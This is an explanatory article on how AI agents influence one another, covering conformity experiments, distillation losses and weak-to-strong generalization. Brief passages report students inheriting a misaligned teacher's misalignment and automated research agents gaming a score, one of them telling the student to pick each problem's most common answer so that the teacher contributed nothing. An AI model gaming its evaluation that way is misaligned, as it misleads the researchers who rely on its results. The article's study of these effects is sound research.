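# Asymmetric influence and alignment between interacting AI agents

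## The routes by which one agent changes another

Influence between two AI agents is asymmetric when, after they interact, one has moved further toward its partner's answers, habits or internal workings than the partner has moved toward it. An agent here is a language model working on a task, usually with a record of earlier messages and sometimes with tools such as a search engine. The receiver is the agent that changes, the source is the agent it moves toward, and adoption is the change. In many pairs each agent is both receiver and source, so the question is usually how much each one moved.

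One AI agent can change another through training or through conversation. In distillation, engineers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can pick up the larger one's style. Engineers also let several models discuss a question and revise their answers, and an agent can drop a correct answer after reading a peer's wrong one. In both cases one model has become more like another, but the distilled model's change lasts after training, while the agent's may vanish when the conversation ends. To tell such cases apart, one needs some knowledge of what a language model computes and where a change to it can be stored.

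### What a language model computes

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. A sampling program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole passage, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains. A model's probabilities can therefore change without changing the text it produces. If the probability of "Paris" after some question falls from 0.95 to 0.55, a program that always picks the most likely token will still print "Paris".

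Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that stay the same from one question to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes with those weights for one particular text. In a transformer, the standard design, the most important activations sit in the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the vector h after layer l is

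hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feedforwardₗ

After the last layer, the model normalises this vector, multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token, and converts the resulting scores into probabilities.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes two properties of this design that matter for influence. Information that one layer writes into the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a state halfway up the model can hold information that never reaches the output. The stream also has no privileged set of axes. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Coordinate 500 in one model therefore has no natural counterpart in another, even if the two give identical answers.

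### Training, messages and internal states

Training is the most durable route. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on new examples. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write full fine-tuning as a step from weights Φ₀ to Φ₀ + ΔΦ, where the change ΔΦ makes the tokens of the example texts more probable. If another model, the teacher, wrote those texts, this step makes the trained model, the student, more like it. The teacher's weights do not change, so the influence is one-way unless someone also trains the teacher on the student's text.

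Full fine-tuning changes every weight, which takes a lot of memory and computation for a large model. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition. For a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns, the adapted matrix is W₀ + BA, where B is d by r, A is r by k, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model. In GPT-3, d and k can both be 12,288, so one such matrix has about 151 million entries, while at rank 4 A and B have 98,304 in total. Hu and colleagues adapted only two of the attention matrices in each layer, which cut the file that stores a fine-tuned GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, and they found that a rank of one or two could be enough. LoRA is also convenient for studying influence because everything the student acquired is in BA, so subtracting BA restores the model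 as it was before contact.

A peer's message influences the receiver without changing its weights. The message enters the receiver's context window, which is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response so far. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the training data. Attention carries information from the message to the position where the answer begins, which changes the activations there. If the message is removed and the model is run again on the remaining text, the probabilities are the same as if the model had never read the message.

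Text can stay in context for a long time. According to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, an undated lesson for users, current flagship Claude models hold up to a million tokens. When the window nears its limit, the application has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. Some products also let the model write notes that the application inserts at the start of later conversations. A peer's claim recorded in such a note can keep influencing the model for weeks after the exchange, without changing its weights. If a developer later trains on the logs, even a passing message can cause a lasting change to the weights.

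The remaining route is for a source to pass activations directly instead of text, for instance residual-stream vectors or its KV cache, the attention keys and values it has stored for the text read so far. A sampled token is a single choice from the vocabulary, whereas the vector behind it has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, so activations can in principle carry far more information. Vectors mean the same thing in two copies of the same model, but the choice of axes is arbitrary, so passing them between different models requires a mapping. As with a message, the effect lasts only as long as the receiver keeps the imported state, though any mapping engineers trained for the transfer remains.

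### How far adoption goes

An agent may state a peer's answer without changing much else. Social psychologists have long made a related distinction in people, which *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) applies to language models. Normative influence comes from wanting the group's acceptance and shows most in public, while informational influence comes from treating others' judgements as evidence and may lead to private acceptance. It is hard to establish whether a language model has anything like a wish for acceptance. Researchers can more easily find out at which levels the receiver changed, by measuring each one separately.

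The receiver's stated answer is the easiest to record, and most studies record nothing else. Its choice of action has to be measured separately. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) measures both a model's answer to a question about its position and its choice among available actions, made through a tool call. It compares the results with an empty context to those after the context has filled up. One can shift without the other, and for an agent with access to real systems, the consequences come from its actions.

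An agent's public statements can also mislead the other agents in its group, who have no other evidence of its views. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) gave agents a private dissenting belief and put them in a group conversation, where they tended to conform in public. Deleting a prompt line that described the group as supportive lowered conformity by only 3.2 percentage points on average, while deleting the instruction to fit in lowered it by about 14. Asked privately afterwards to estimate the group's opinion, the agents gave figures 14 to 38 points below the true 80%. The "private belief" was itself a line in the prompt, so this is weaker evidence about views that a model brings from its training.

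A receiver's representations, the patterns of activations by which it encodes inputs or concepts, underlie both its statements and its choices. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested agents on questions with an unspoken middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The agent first answered alone. Scripted peers then unanimously gave a wrong answer that belonged to another fact, such as Rome, and the agent answered again. Ni and Zou decoded the residual stream into words at the start of the second answer and looked for the middle step, "Spain", which nobody had mentioned. Among agents that gave in, the middle step appeared in the top 100 tokens more often than an unrelated control entity did. The difference was 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 24 in Gemma-4-E4B and 22 in Qwen3.6-27B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B.

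So three of the four models could output the majority's answer while still encoding a premise that points to their own answer. The 85-point figure for Qwen3.5-4B covers only the 8% of questions on which it gave in, so it doesn't describe the model's typical behaviour under pressure.

Ni and Zou also call their finding a represented premise rather than a belief. The same agents encoded the premise behind their peers' answer as well.

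The last level is the influence that remains after the exchange, which researchers can test by clearing the context and asking the model again. A model that has only read messages returns to its earlier probabilities unless a note or summary carries their content into the new context, while a trained student model answers from its changed weights.

### Two meanings of alignment

*Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) defines representational alignment as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Value alignment is the goal of building a model whose values match those of humans. A model can have one kind of alignment without the other. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), students that learned from a misaligned teacher moved closer to it in behaviour and became more misaligned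 themselves.

Agreement in behaviour does not show that two agents have the same representations either. Muttenthaler and colleagues give the example of the sorting algorithms quicksort and bubblesort, which return the same sorted list by very different steps.

The axes of two models do not correspond, so comparing their activations number by number is pointless. Representational similarity analysis, which comes from neuroscience, instead compares the relations between inputs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure for both brains and computational models. Researchers show both systems the same inputs, say 100 sentences, and record the activation pattern for each. Within each system, they compute how dissimilar every pair of patterns is, which gives a 100 by 100 table. They then correlate the two tables. Nili and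 colleagues recommend a rank correlation, which measures only whether the pairs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other. This is a little like comparing two maps of the same towns by the distances between them, where it doesn't matter if one map is upside down or in miles.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, follows the same idea with inner products in place of distances. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, use is

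CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator measures how far the two tables of similarities between inputs agree, and the denominator removes the effect of overall scale. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) interprets the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centred tables, running from 0 to 1.

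CKA stays the same when either space is rotated or uniformly rescaled, but changes when some directions are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues designed it this way because, as they prove, an index that stays the same under every invertible linear transformation cannot distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs.

No single measure of similarity is authoritative. Muttenthaler and colleagues imagine one system that devotes 99% of its neurons to signal A and 1% to signal B, and another with the proportions reversed. The two systems are identical under regression, which tests whether one set of activations can predict the other, but very dissimilar under representational similarity analysis.

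### Why similarity does not show direction

CKA(X, Y) equals CKA(Y, X). If the score between two models rises after they interact, the rise is the same whether the first moved, the second moved or both did. A one-dimensional example makes the loss of information plain. Two agents start at positions 0 and 10 on some scale and end at 1 and 3. The gap has fallen from 10 to 2, and the second agent made 7 of the 8 units of movement. Other histories produce the same gaps:

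| First agent | Second agent | Gap before and after | Second agent's share of the movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 to 3 | 10, then 2 | 7 of 8 |
| 0 to 4 | 10 to 6 | 10, then 2 | 4 of 8 |
| 0 to 7 | 10 to 9 | 10, then 2 | 1 of 8 |

Switching to an asymmetric measure does not help. Muttenthaler and colleagues list several "directional" measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one probability distribution approximates another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, even when they come from two models that have never had any contact.

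To determine the direction of influence, researchers need to measure each agent before and after the interaction and compare its positions with the partner's starting position. In the example, the first agent's final position, 1, is 9 units from where the second began, so it came 1 unit closer. The second agent's final position, 3, is 3 units from where the first began, so it came 7 units closer. Comparing each agent with its partner's current position would hide this difference, because both would appear to have closed the gap by 8. The method is practical with language models because researchers can save a copy of each model, or of its activations on a fixed set of inputs, and compare the later state of one with the saved state of the other. Since representations have many dimensions, a model can change a lot without getting closer to its partner, so total change and change toward the partner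 need to be measured separately.

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) applies this logic to answers. Two models independently label the same text ten times each, which gives a starting probability for each label. Where they disagree, one model receives the other's label and explanation and labels the text again, and an influence score summarises the shift in its probabilities. The researchers then swap the roles on the same texts, because otherwise a difference between the two directions could reflect which model got the harder items. They also keep a separate score for cases in which a model moves away from its peer, which an average could hide.

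A before-and-after difference can still include change that would have happened anyway. Suppose the second agent, left alone and asked again, drifts from 10 to 8. Then contact accounts for only 5 of the 7 units it moved. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measured such effects in six open-weight models across seven question sets by counting how often an initially correct answer turned wrong on a second asking. Answers turned wrong in 10.3% of cases after a plain request to double-check and in 19.7% after six neutral reminder lines. Six lines that asserted a wrong answer, with no speaker attached, raised the rate to 66.5%. Attributing those lines to a panel of experts raised it further to 79.4%, while attributing them to bare labels such as "Person 1" lowered it to 57.4%.

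Which of these baselines to subtract depends on the question. The plain re-ask and the neutral lines are the right baseline for testing whether a receiver took up an answer. If the question is whether it mattered that a peer gave the answer, the baseline is the same text without a speaker, and most of the apparent deference disappears. The models were small, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and six repetitions is a lot, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems or a single message. For training, a comparable control is a student trained for the same number of steps on the same prompts, but with answers from an unmodified copy of itself.

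## Training a student on a teacher's outputs

Distillation began as a way to reduce the computation needed to run a model. Engineers trained a large network, or an ensemble whose predictions they averaged, and then trained a small network to imitate it. Developers of language models now also use distillation to give one model skills that another already has. How much the student can learn from the teacher depends on what the training loss compares, which may be a single sampled token at each position, the probabilities of all tokens, or the models' internal activations.

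### What each loss passes on

The simplest method is to fine-tune the student on text that the teacher has written. For a prompt x, the teacher writes tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, and training lowers

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where q is the student's probability for the next token. This needs nothing but text, so it works even when the teacher's developer keeps its weights and probabilities private. It also passes on the least per token. If the teacher gave one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3, the text contains only the word that the sampling program picked, and it takes many samples from the same prompt to reveal the ratio.

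Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, had the student match the teacher's probabilities instead. A classifier computes a score, or logit, vᵢ for each class i, and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T)

The temperature T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The student minimises the cross-entropy −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ between the teacher's probabilities pᵢ and its own qᵢ, with both models at the same raised temperature, and returns to a temperature of 1 after training. Raising the temperature helps because much of what a good classifier has learned is in its very small probabilities. One image of a handwritten 2 might get a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while another 2 gets the reverse. These numbers show which 2s look like 3s, but at a temperature of 1 they are too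 small to affect the loss. A temperature of 20 replaces the ratio of each probability to the top class's probability with its twentieth root, so a ratio of one in a million becomes about 0.50 and one in a billion becomes about 0.35.

For each of the student's logits zᵢ, the gradient of this loss is (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T. Training therefore raises the logits of classes to which the student gives less probability than the teacher does, and lowers the others. At high temperatures the gradient approaches (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²) for N classes, provided each model's logits average zero, so the student learns to match the teacher's logits. To offset the T² in the denominator, Hinton and colleagues multiply this loss by T² when they combine it with a second term for the correct labels.

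Hinton and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 test errors. A smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained alone but only 74 when also trained to match the teacher's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, and only 14 after they corrected its bias against answering "3". They chose the size of that correction by test performance, which makes the result look slightly better than it should. Still, nearly everything the student had learned about 3s must have come from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to other digits. A later section describes traits that pass from teacher to student through data with no visible connection to those traits.

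A temperature of 20 would be far too high for distilling a language model. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that a temperature of 2 worked best for distilling Qwen models on mathematics. At a temperature of 5, the accuracy of a student with half a billion parameters fell to 8.3%. This is probably because the vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, and a high temperature shifts much of the probability to tokens that make no sense in context.

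The teacher's activations can also serve as the target. In the usual form of this feature-based distillation, engineers choose a layer in each model and minimise

L = ‖W·h_student − h_teacher‖²

where each h is a vector of activations on the same input, and W is a matrix that they train along with the student. The matrix is necessary because the two models can differ in width and their axes do not correspond. This loss can pass on information that never reaches the teacher's output, such as how it encodes an intermediate step, but it requires access to the teacher's internals.

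All of these methods can run on text that somebody wrote in advance, which means the student never trains on its own mistakes. When it later writes alone, one odd token can lead it into a passage unlike anything in its training data. On-policy distillation avoids this mismatch by having the student write the text. The teacher then reads the student's response, and both models give probabilities for the next token at every position. With p for the teacher and q for the student, as above, the loss in Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, is

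L = E[ Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) ], with KL(q ‖ p) = Σᵢ qᵢ log(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where E is the average over prompts and the student's responses. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, or reverse KL. Forward KL is KL(p ‖ q), with the teacher first, and differs from Hinton's cross-entropy at temperature 1 only by a constant. Engineers can choose the direction separately from who writes the text. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, use reverse KL on the student's text for mathematics, and a compromise between the two directions for other tasks.

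Computing the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory, so Li and colleagues describe two versions that need less. One covers only the student's k most probable tokens. The other, more common version covers only the token y that the student wrote, with the loss log q(y) − log p(y). Averaged over the student's samples, this loss equals the reverse KL. Implementations use it as a penalty on the sampled token rather than differentiating it directly, because the teacher's term does not depend on the student's weights and the gradient of log q(y) averages to zero. Li and colleagues report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all used on-policy distillation. However, a stronger teacher sometimes fails to improve the student at all, as the next section discusses.

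### Which tokens each loss pushes on

Suppose there are three possible next tokens. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With natural logarithms, which give the result in units called nats:

Forward KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.659 + 0 − 0.161 ≈ 0.498

Reverse KL = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.220 + 0 + 0.805 ≈ 0.585

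The largest term in the forward KL comes from token A, the teacher's favourite, which the student neglects. In the reverse KL it comes from token C, which the student favours and the teacher considers unlikely. What training does to each token depends on the gradient with respect to the student's logits. That is qᵢ − pᵢ for forward KL, and qᵢ(ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − KL(q ‖ p)) for reverse KL. A training step moves each logit in the opposite direction:

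| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from forward KL | Push from reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | +0.40 | +0.34 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | +0.18 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.51 |

Both losses raise A and lower C. Reverse KL lowers C more and also raises B, even though the student's probability for B already matches the teacher's, because B's log ratio of 0 is below the student's average of 0.585. Later steps would undo any overshoot, since both losses reach zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

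Fine-tuning on sampled text gives the same average push as forward KL, but with much more noise. If the teacher's sampled token is A, the pushes on the three logits are +0.8, −0.3 and −0.5. If it is C, they are −0.2, −0.3 and +0.5, which moves both A and C in the wrong direction. Weighted by how often the teacher writes each token, the pushes average +0.4, 0 and −0.4. Enough sampled text therefore conveys the teacher's probabilities.

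In the sampled-token version of on-policy distillation, half of the student's samples are C, and each brings a penalty of ln 5, or 1.61. A fifth are A, and each brings a reward of 1.10. If the student's probability for A were one in a million, it would almost never write A or receive that reward. This version is therefore good at correcting what the student already writes, but slow to introduce anything new.

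The direction of the divergence matters most when the student is too small to match the teacher everywhere. Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.495 to each of two good continuations and 0.01 to a bad one. One student gives each continuation a third, and another gives 0.98 to one good continuation and 0.01 to each of the others. Forward KL is lower for the first student (0.36 against 1.59), so minimising it favours spreading probability out, even onto the bad continuation. Reverse KL is lower for the second (0.63 against 0.91), so minimising it favours committing to one good answer. That is a plausible reason to prefer reverse KL for models that write text. However, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference between their three distillation methods in average scores on mathematics or commonsense reasoning, although they did find a large difference in following instructions.

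### How closely students match their teachers

Minimizing any of these losses on all inputs would produce a copy of the teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested how closely students match their teachers' predictions, which they called fidelity and distinguished from accuracy on new inputs. They measured fidelity mainly by how often the two models' top answers agree. When they distilled a small digit classifier into a student with the same architecture, agreement exceeded 99%. With a larger image classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, agreement on test images stayed below 80%, even though the student again had the teacher's architecture. Their best result, with an ensemble of five networks as the teacher, was 86%.

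Even 86% overstates the teacher's influence, since two accurate models agree on many images because both are right. Stanton and colleagues therefore compared each student with one distilled in the same way from a second, independently trained teacher. These control students often agreed with the first teacher nearly as much as its own student did.

The student had the same architecture as the teacher and could have held the same weights, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the poor match. A shortage of data was not the main cause either, because Stanton and colleagues found that the student did not match the teacher even on the images used for distillation. The training procedure was settling on a worse solution than one they knew to exist. In a simplified setting, agreement on those images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and only 83% after 5,000. It came close to 100% when they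 started the student at least 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, but not when they started it 25% of the way or less.

Some students started from the weights the teacher had before training. This made their representations slightly more similar to the teacher's, with CKA in the middle of the network rising from 0.925 to 0.937, but they agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% from a random start. So a student's activations can be closer to its teacher's without its answers matching the teacher's more often.

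A student that copied its teacher perfectly would have the same accuracy, so it can outperform the teacher only by differing from it. Stanton and colleagues found that when the teacher was a single network of the same size as the student, more distillation data raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered the student's accuracy. When the teacher was a more accurate ensemble of three networks, more data raised both agreement and accuracy.

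Newer work mostly confirms that students improve without copying, but the relation between improvement and copying varies. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that fidelity always fell short of 100%, yet on small datasets the gains from distillation were largest where fidelity was highest. Ramesh and colleagues tested language models and found that distillation raised the smallest Qwen student's average mathematics score by 10.4%. But across students, agreement with the teacher's final answers did not correlate significantly with performance on four of six mathematics benchmarks, and correlated negatively on the other two. Overlap in the wording of the reasoning did not predict performance either.

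When Ramesh and colleagues added a lot of random noise to the teacher's logits, one student's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 5.9%, so the teacher's outputs did matter. Students probably take from the teacher what helps with the task and reproduce its wording and particular errors less reliably.

Students do take on some of their teacher's errors. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) covers small classifiers for jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30 pairs tested, and reduced the divergence by more than half on average. On jets where a student trained without a teacher did better than the teacher, distillation pulled distilled students toward the teacher's mistakes. Overall, it removed many more mistakes than it added.

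For agents, the sequence of actions matters as well as the final answer. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on records of Claude's work. The student used every type of action the teacher used, but its successful runs shared only about 20% of the teacher's "tool signatures", and its failed runs about 19%. That difference is too small to suggest that closer imitation made the student succeed.

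Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can match its teacher's perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and still differ in truthfulness or ethics. Their repair method illustrates how loosely perplexity is connected to these qualities, since it improved an ethics score by 5 to 9% in students from the GPT-2 family while worsening perplexity by at most 1.6%.

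### A student more capable than its teacher

Engineers usually want a small student to copy a better teacher as closely as it can. If the student is the more capable of the two, a faithful copy would be a waste. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this case at OpenAI as an analogy for people supervising AI systems that are smarter than they are. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. They scored the result as the performance gap recovered:

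PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 70%, and the ceiling is 80%. A student that only equals its teacher has a PGR of 0.

The students outperformed their teachers in almost every setting, but the size of the improvement varied widely. On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the weakest teachers and could exceed 40% when teacher and student were closer in size. The PGR was usually around 10% when the task was to predict which chatbot responses people prefer. Burns and colleagues improved the language results by adding a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's label. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this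 raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The most natural explanation is that the large model had already learned most of what the task needs during pretraining, and the weak labels mainly showed it which task to do. In support of this, Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the weak labels, despite their errors, made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the frozen model's last-layer activations averaged 72% accuracy before the fine-tuning, and the same kind of classifier averaged 78% after it.

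The students also copied some of their teachers' errors. They agreed with the teachers more often than the teachers were right, which is only possible if they shared some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Longer training could make the copying worse. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before the student had seen all the data once. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may find human errors easier to imitate, since they train on so much human text, and that their own students may have seen the tasks during pretraining, either of which would make the results look too good.

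Since then, AI agents have found much better methods, at least for small models. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and partly on code, with 0.47. The second-best worked on mathematics but worsened results on code. Another of the agents' methods had scored 0.78 on chat, but it improved Claude Sonnet 4, a production-scale model, by only half a point, which was within the noise.

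A student can reach a high PGR while learning little from its teacher. The method that Wen and colleagues tried on Sonnet 4 estimates where the weak labels are unreliable and relies on the strong model's own judgement there. In some entries the teacher contributed nothing. One agent noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, and told the student to choose it. The researchers disqualified such entries, which they could not have identified from the score alone.

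### Why disagreement can measure the gain

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a student's error is at most its teacher's error minus the disagreement between them. Error here is a mean squared difference. For two functions f and g, let

d(f, g) = E[(f(x) − g(x))²]

averaged over inputs x. Let f* be the truth, w the teacher and V the set of functions that the student can learn. There are three assumptions. V is convex, so any weighted average of two functions in V is also in V. The truth f* is in V. And training finds the student s in V that is closest to the teacher, so that d(s, w) is as small as possible.

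The proof considers what would happen if the student moved slightly toward the truth. For t between 0 and 1, the function s + t(f* − s) is an average of s and f*, so it is in V. It can't be closer to the teacher than s is. Expanding the square gives

d(s + t(f* − s), w) = d(s, w) + 2t·E[(s − w)(f* − s)] + t²·d(f*, s) ≥ d(s, w)

Subtracting d(s, w), dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves E[(s − w)(f* − s)] ≥ 0. The teacher's error expands in the same way:

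d(w, f*) = d(s, f*) + d(s, w) + 2E[(s − w)(f* − s)] ≥ d(s, f*) + d(s, w)

so that

d(s, f*) ≤ d(w, f*) − d(s, w)

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the trained student still disagrees with it by 0.08, the student's error is at most 0.22.

A small example shows where the improvement comes from. Suppose the right answer is 0 on two inputs, the teacher answers 0.8 and −0.4, and the student can only give the same answer to both. The student gets closest to the teacher by answering with the average, 0.2. The teacher's mean squared error is (0.64 + 0.16)/2 = 0.40, and the mean squared disagreement between student and teacher is 0.36. The student's error is 0.04, exactly the difference. The student averaged out the part of the teacher's error that varied between inputs, because it could not represent that part, and kept the part that was the same on both.

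The bound depends mainly on the assumption that the student can learn the truth exactly. Charikar and colleagues show that if the student can only get close to the truth, or has only a limited number of labels, the bound needs extra error terms, which can be large. On a dataset of molecular properties, the bound without these terms put the best student's error at no more than 0.90, but the error was 1.07. For all eight teachers they list, the student's error exceeded this bound, by 0.04 to 0.17. The student with the lowest bound still had the lowest error. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that the student had the worse representations, its disagreement with the teacher measured how much accuracy it had lost. Disagreement alone therefore doesn't show whether a student has corrected its teacher or failed to learn.

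Convexity holds if engineers freeze a network and train only its last linear layer, but generally not if they train all its weights. Squared error is also the wrong loss for a language model. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. It relaxes convexity by letting the student be a weighted average of k models, which adds an error term that vanishes as k grows. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) drops the convexity assumption by adding a residual term to the bound. That term is zero or negative when the class is convex, but otherwise it can be positive and cancel the guaranteed gain.

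In Charikar's setting, training the student to fit the teacher as closely as possible is harmless because the student cannot fully represent the teacher's errors. A large language model with all its weights free can represent nearly any error its teacher makes. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, such a student should end up imitating the teacher perfectly, which would bring the disagreement and the PGR to zero. Its advantage over the teacher therefore depends on stopping training before that point. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for classification. Its bounds are more favourable when the weak teacher is accurate and well calibrated and the student does not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

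## Why a stronger teacher can teach less

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions and the teacher only gives probabilities for their tokens. A model that solves problems well may still give unhelpful probabilities on another model's text. Li and colleagues found pairs in which a higher-scoring teacher taught the student little or nothing, and one pair in which it made the student worse. They studied only mathematics and tested each model on three sets of competition problems, with 16 attempts per problem.

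| Student | Teacher | What the teacher is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base-GRPO | A larger base model after RL | Larger gain |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B | A larger model with ordinary post-training | Smaller gain |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | A larger model from the same pipeline | Little gain |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after RL | The same larger model after RL on mathematics | Much larger gain |
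| R1-Distill-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | A larger model from the same pipeline | Little or no gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | R1-Distill-7B after RL | Much larger gain |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | The student itself after RL | Over 80% of the gap closed |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | The student itself before RL | Loss of the gains from RL |
| JustRL-1.5B | R1-Distill-7B | A larger, slightly better model | Loss of the gains from RL |

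RL stands for reinforcement learning, which here means training that rewards a model for correct final answers. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. A base model has had only pretraining.

### Compatible habits and something new to learn

The two teachers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base had broadly similar scores, yet the student learned more from the one that had gone straight from pretraining to RL. Li and colleagues attribute this to compatible "thinking patterns", meaning roughly the way a model tends to reason on the page. They measure compatibility by the overlap ratio:

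overlap = average over t of |Sₜ ∩ Tₜ| / k

Here Sₜ and Tₜ are the k tokens that the student and the teacher rate most probable at position t of the student's response. With k = 16, as in most of the experiments, an overlap of 75% means that 12 tokens appear on both lists. The better teacher started with a higher overlap. The other teacher's overlap caught up later in training, but its student's accuracy did not.

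Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must be compatible with its student and also have knowledge that the student has not already seen in training. R1-Distill-1.5B gained little from R1-Distill-7B, which had learned from the same data in the same way. After further RL, the 7B model became a much better teacher, and the student closed a larger share of the gap between them. The Qwen pair showed the same pattern.

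JustRL-1.5B, which taught R1-Distill-1.5B well, is that same model after RL. It probably taught the student mostly to use its existing abilities better, so "knowledge" may be too strong a word for what it passed on.

### Reverse distillation

To test both conditions, Li and colleagues used JustRL-1.5B as the student. They first distilled it from R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it was before RL, and its accuracy fell almost exactly to its pre-RL level. This is unsurprising because the reverse KL loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher.

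The next teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which scores slightly higher than the student, JustRL-1.5B, did at the start. The student fell to about the same level as before, along a nearly identical training curve. A perfect copy of the teacher would have scored slightly higher than the student's starting point, so the student must have picked up some of the teacher's habits without the accuracy the larger model achieves with them. The student's size alone did not rule out that accuracy, because it had almost reached it before this training with different habits.

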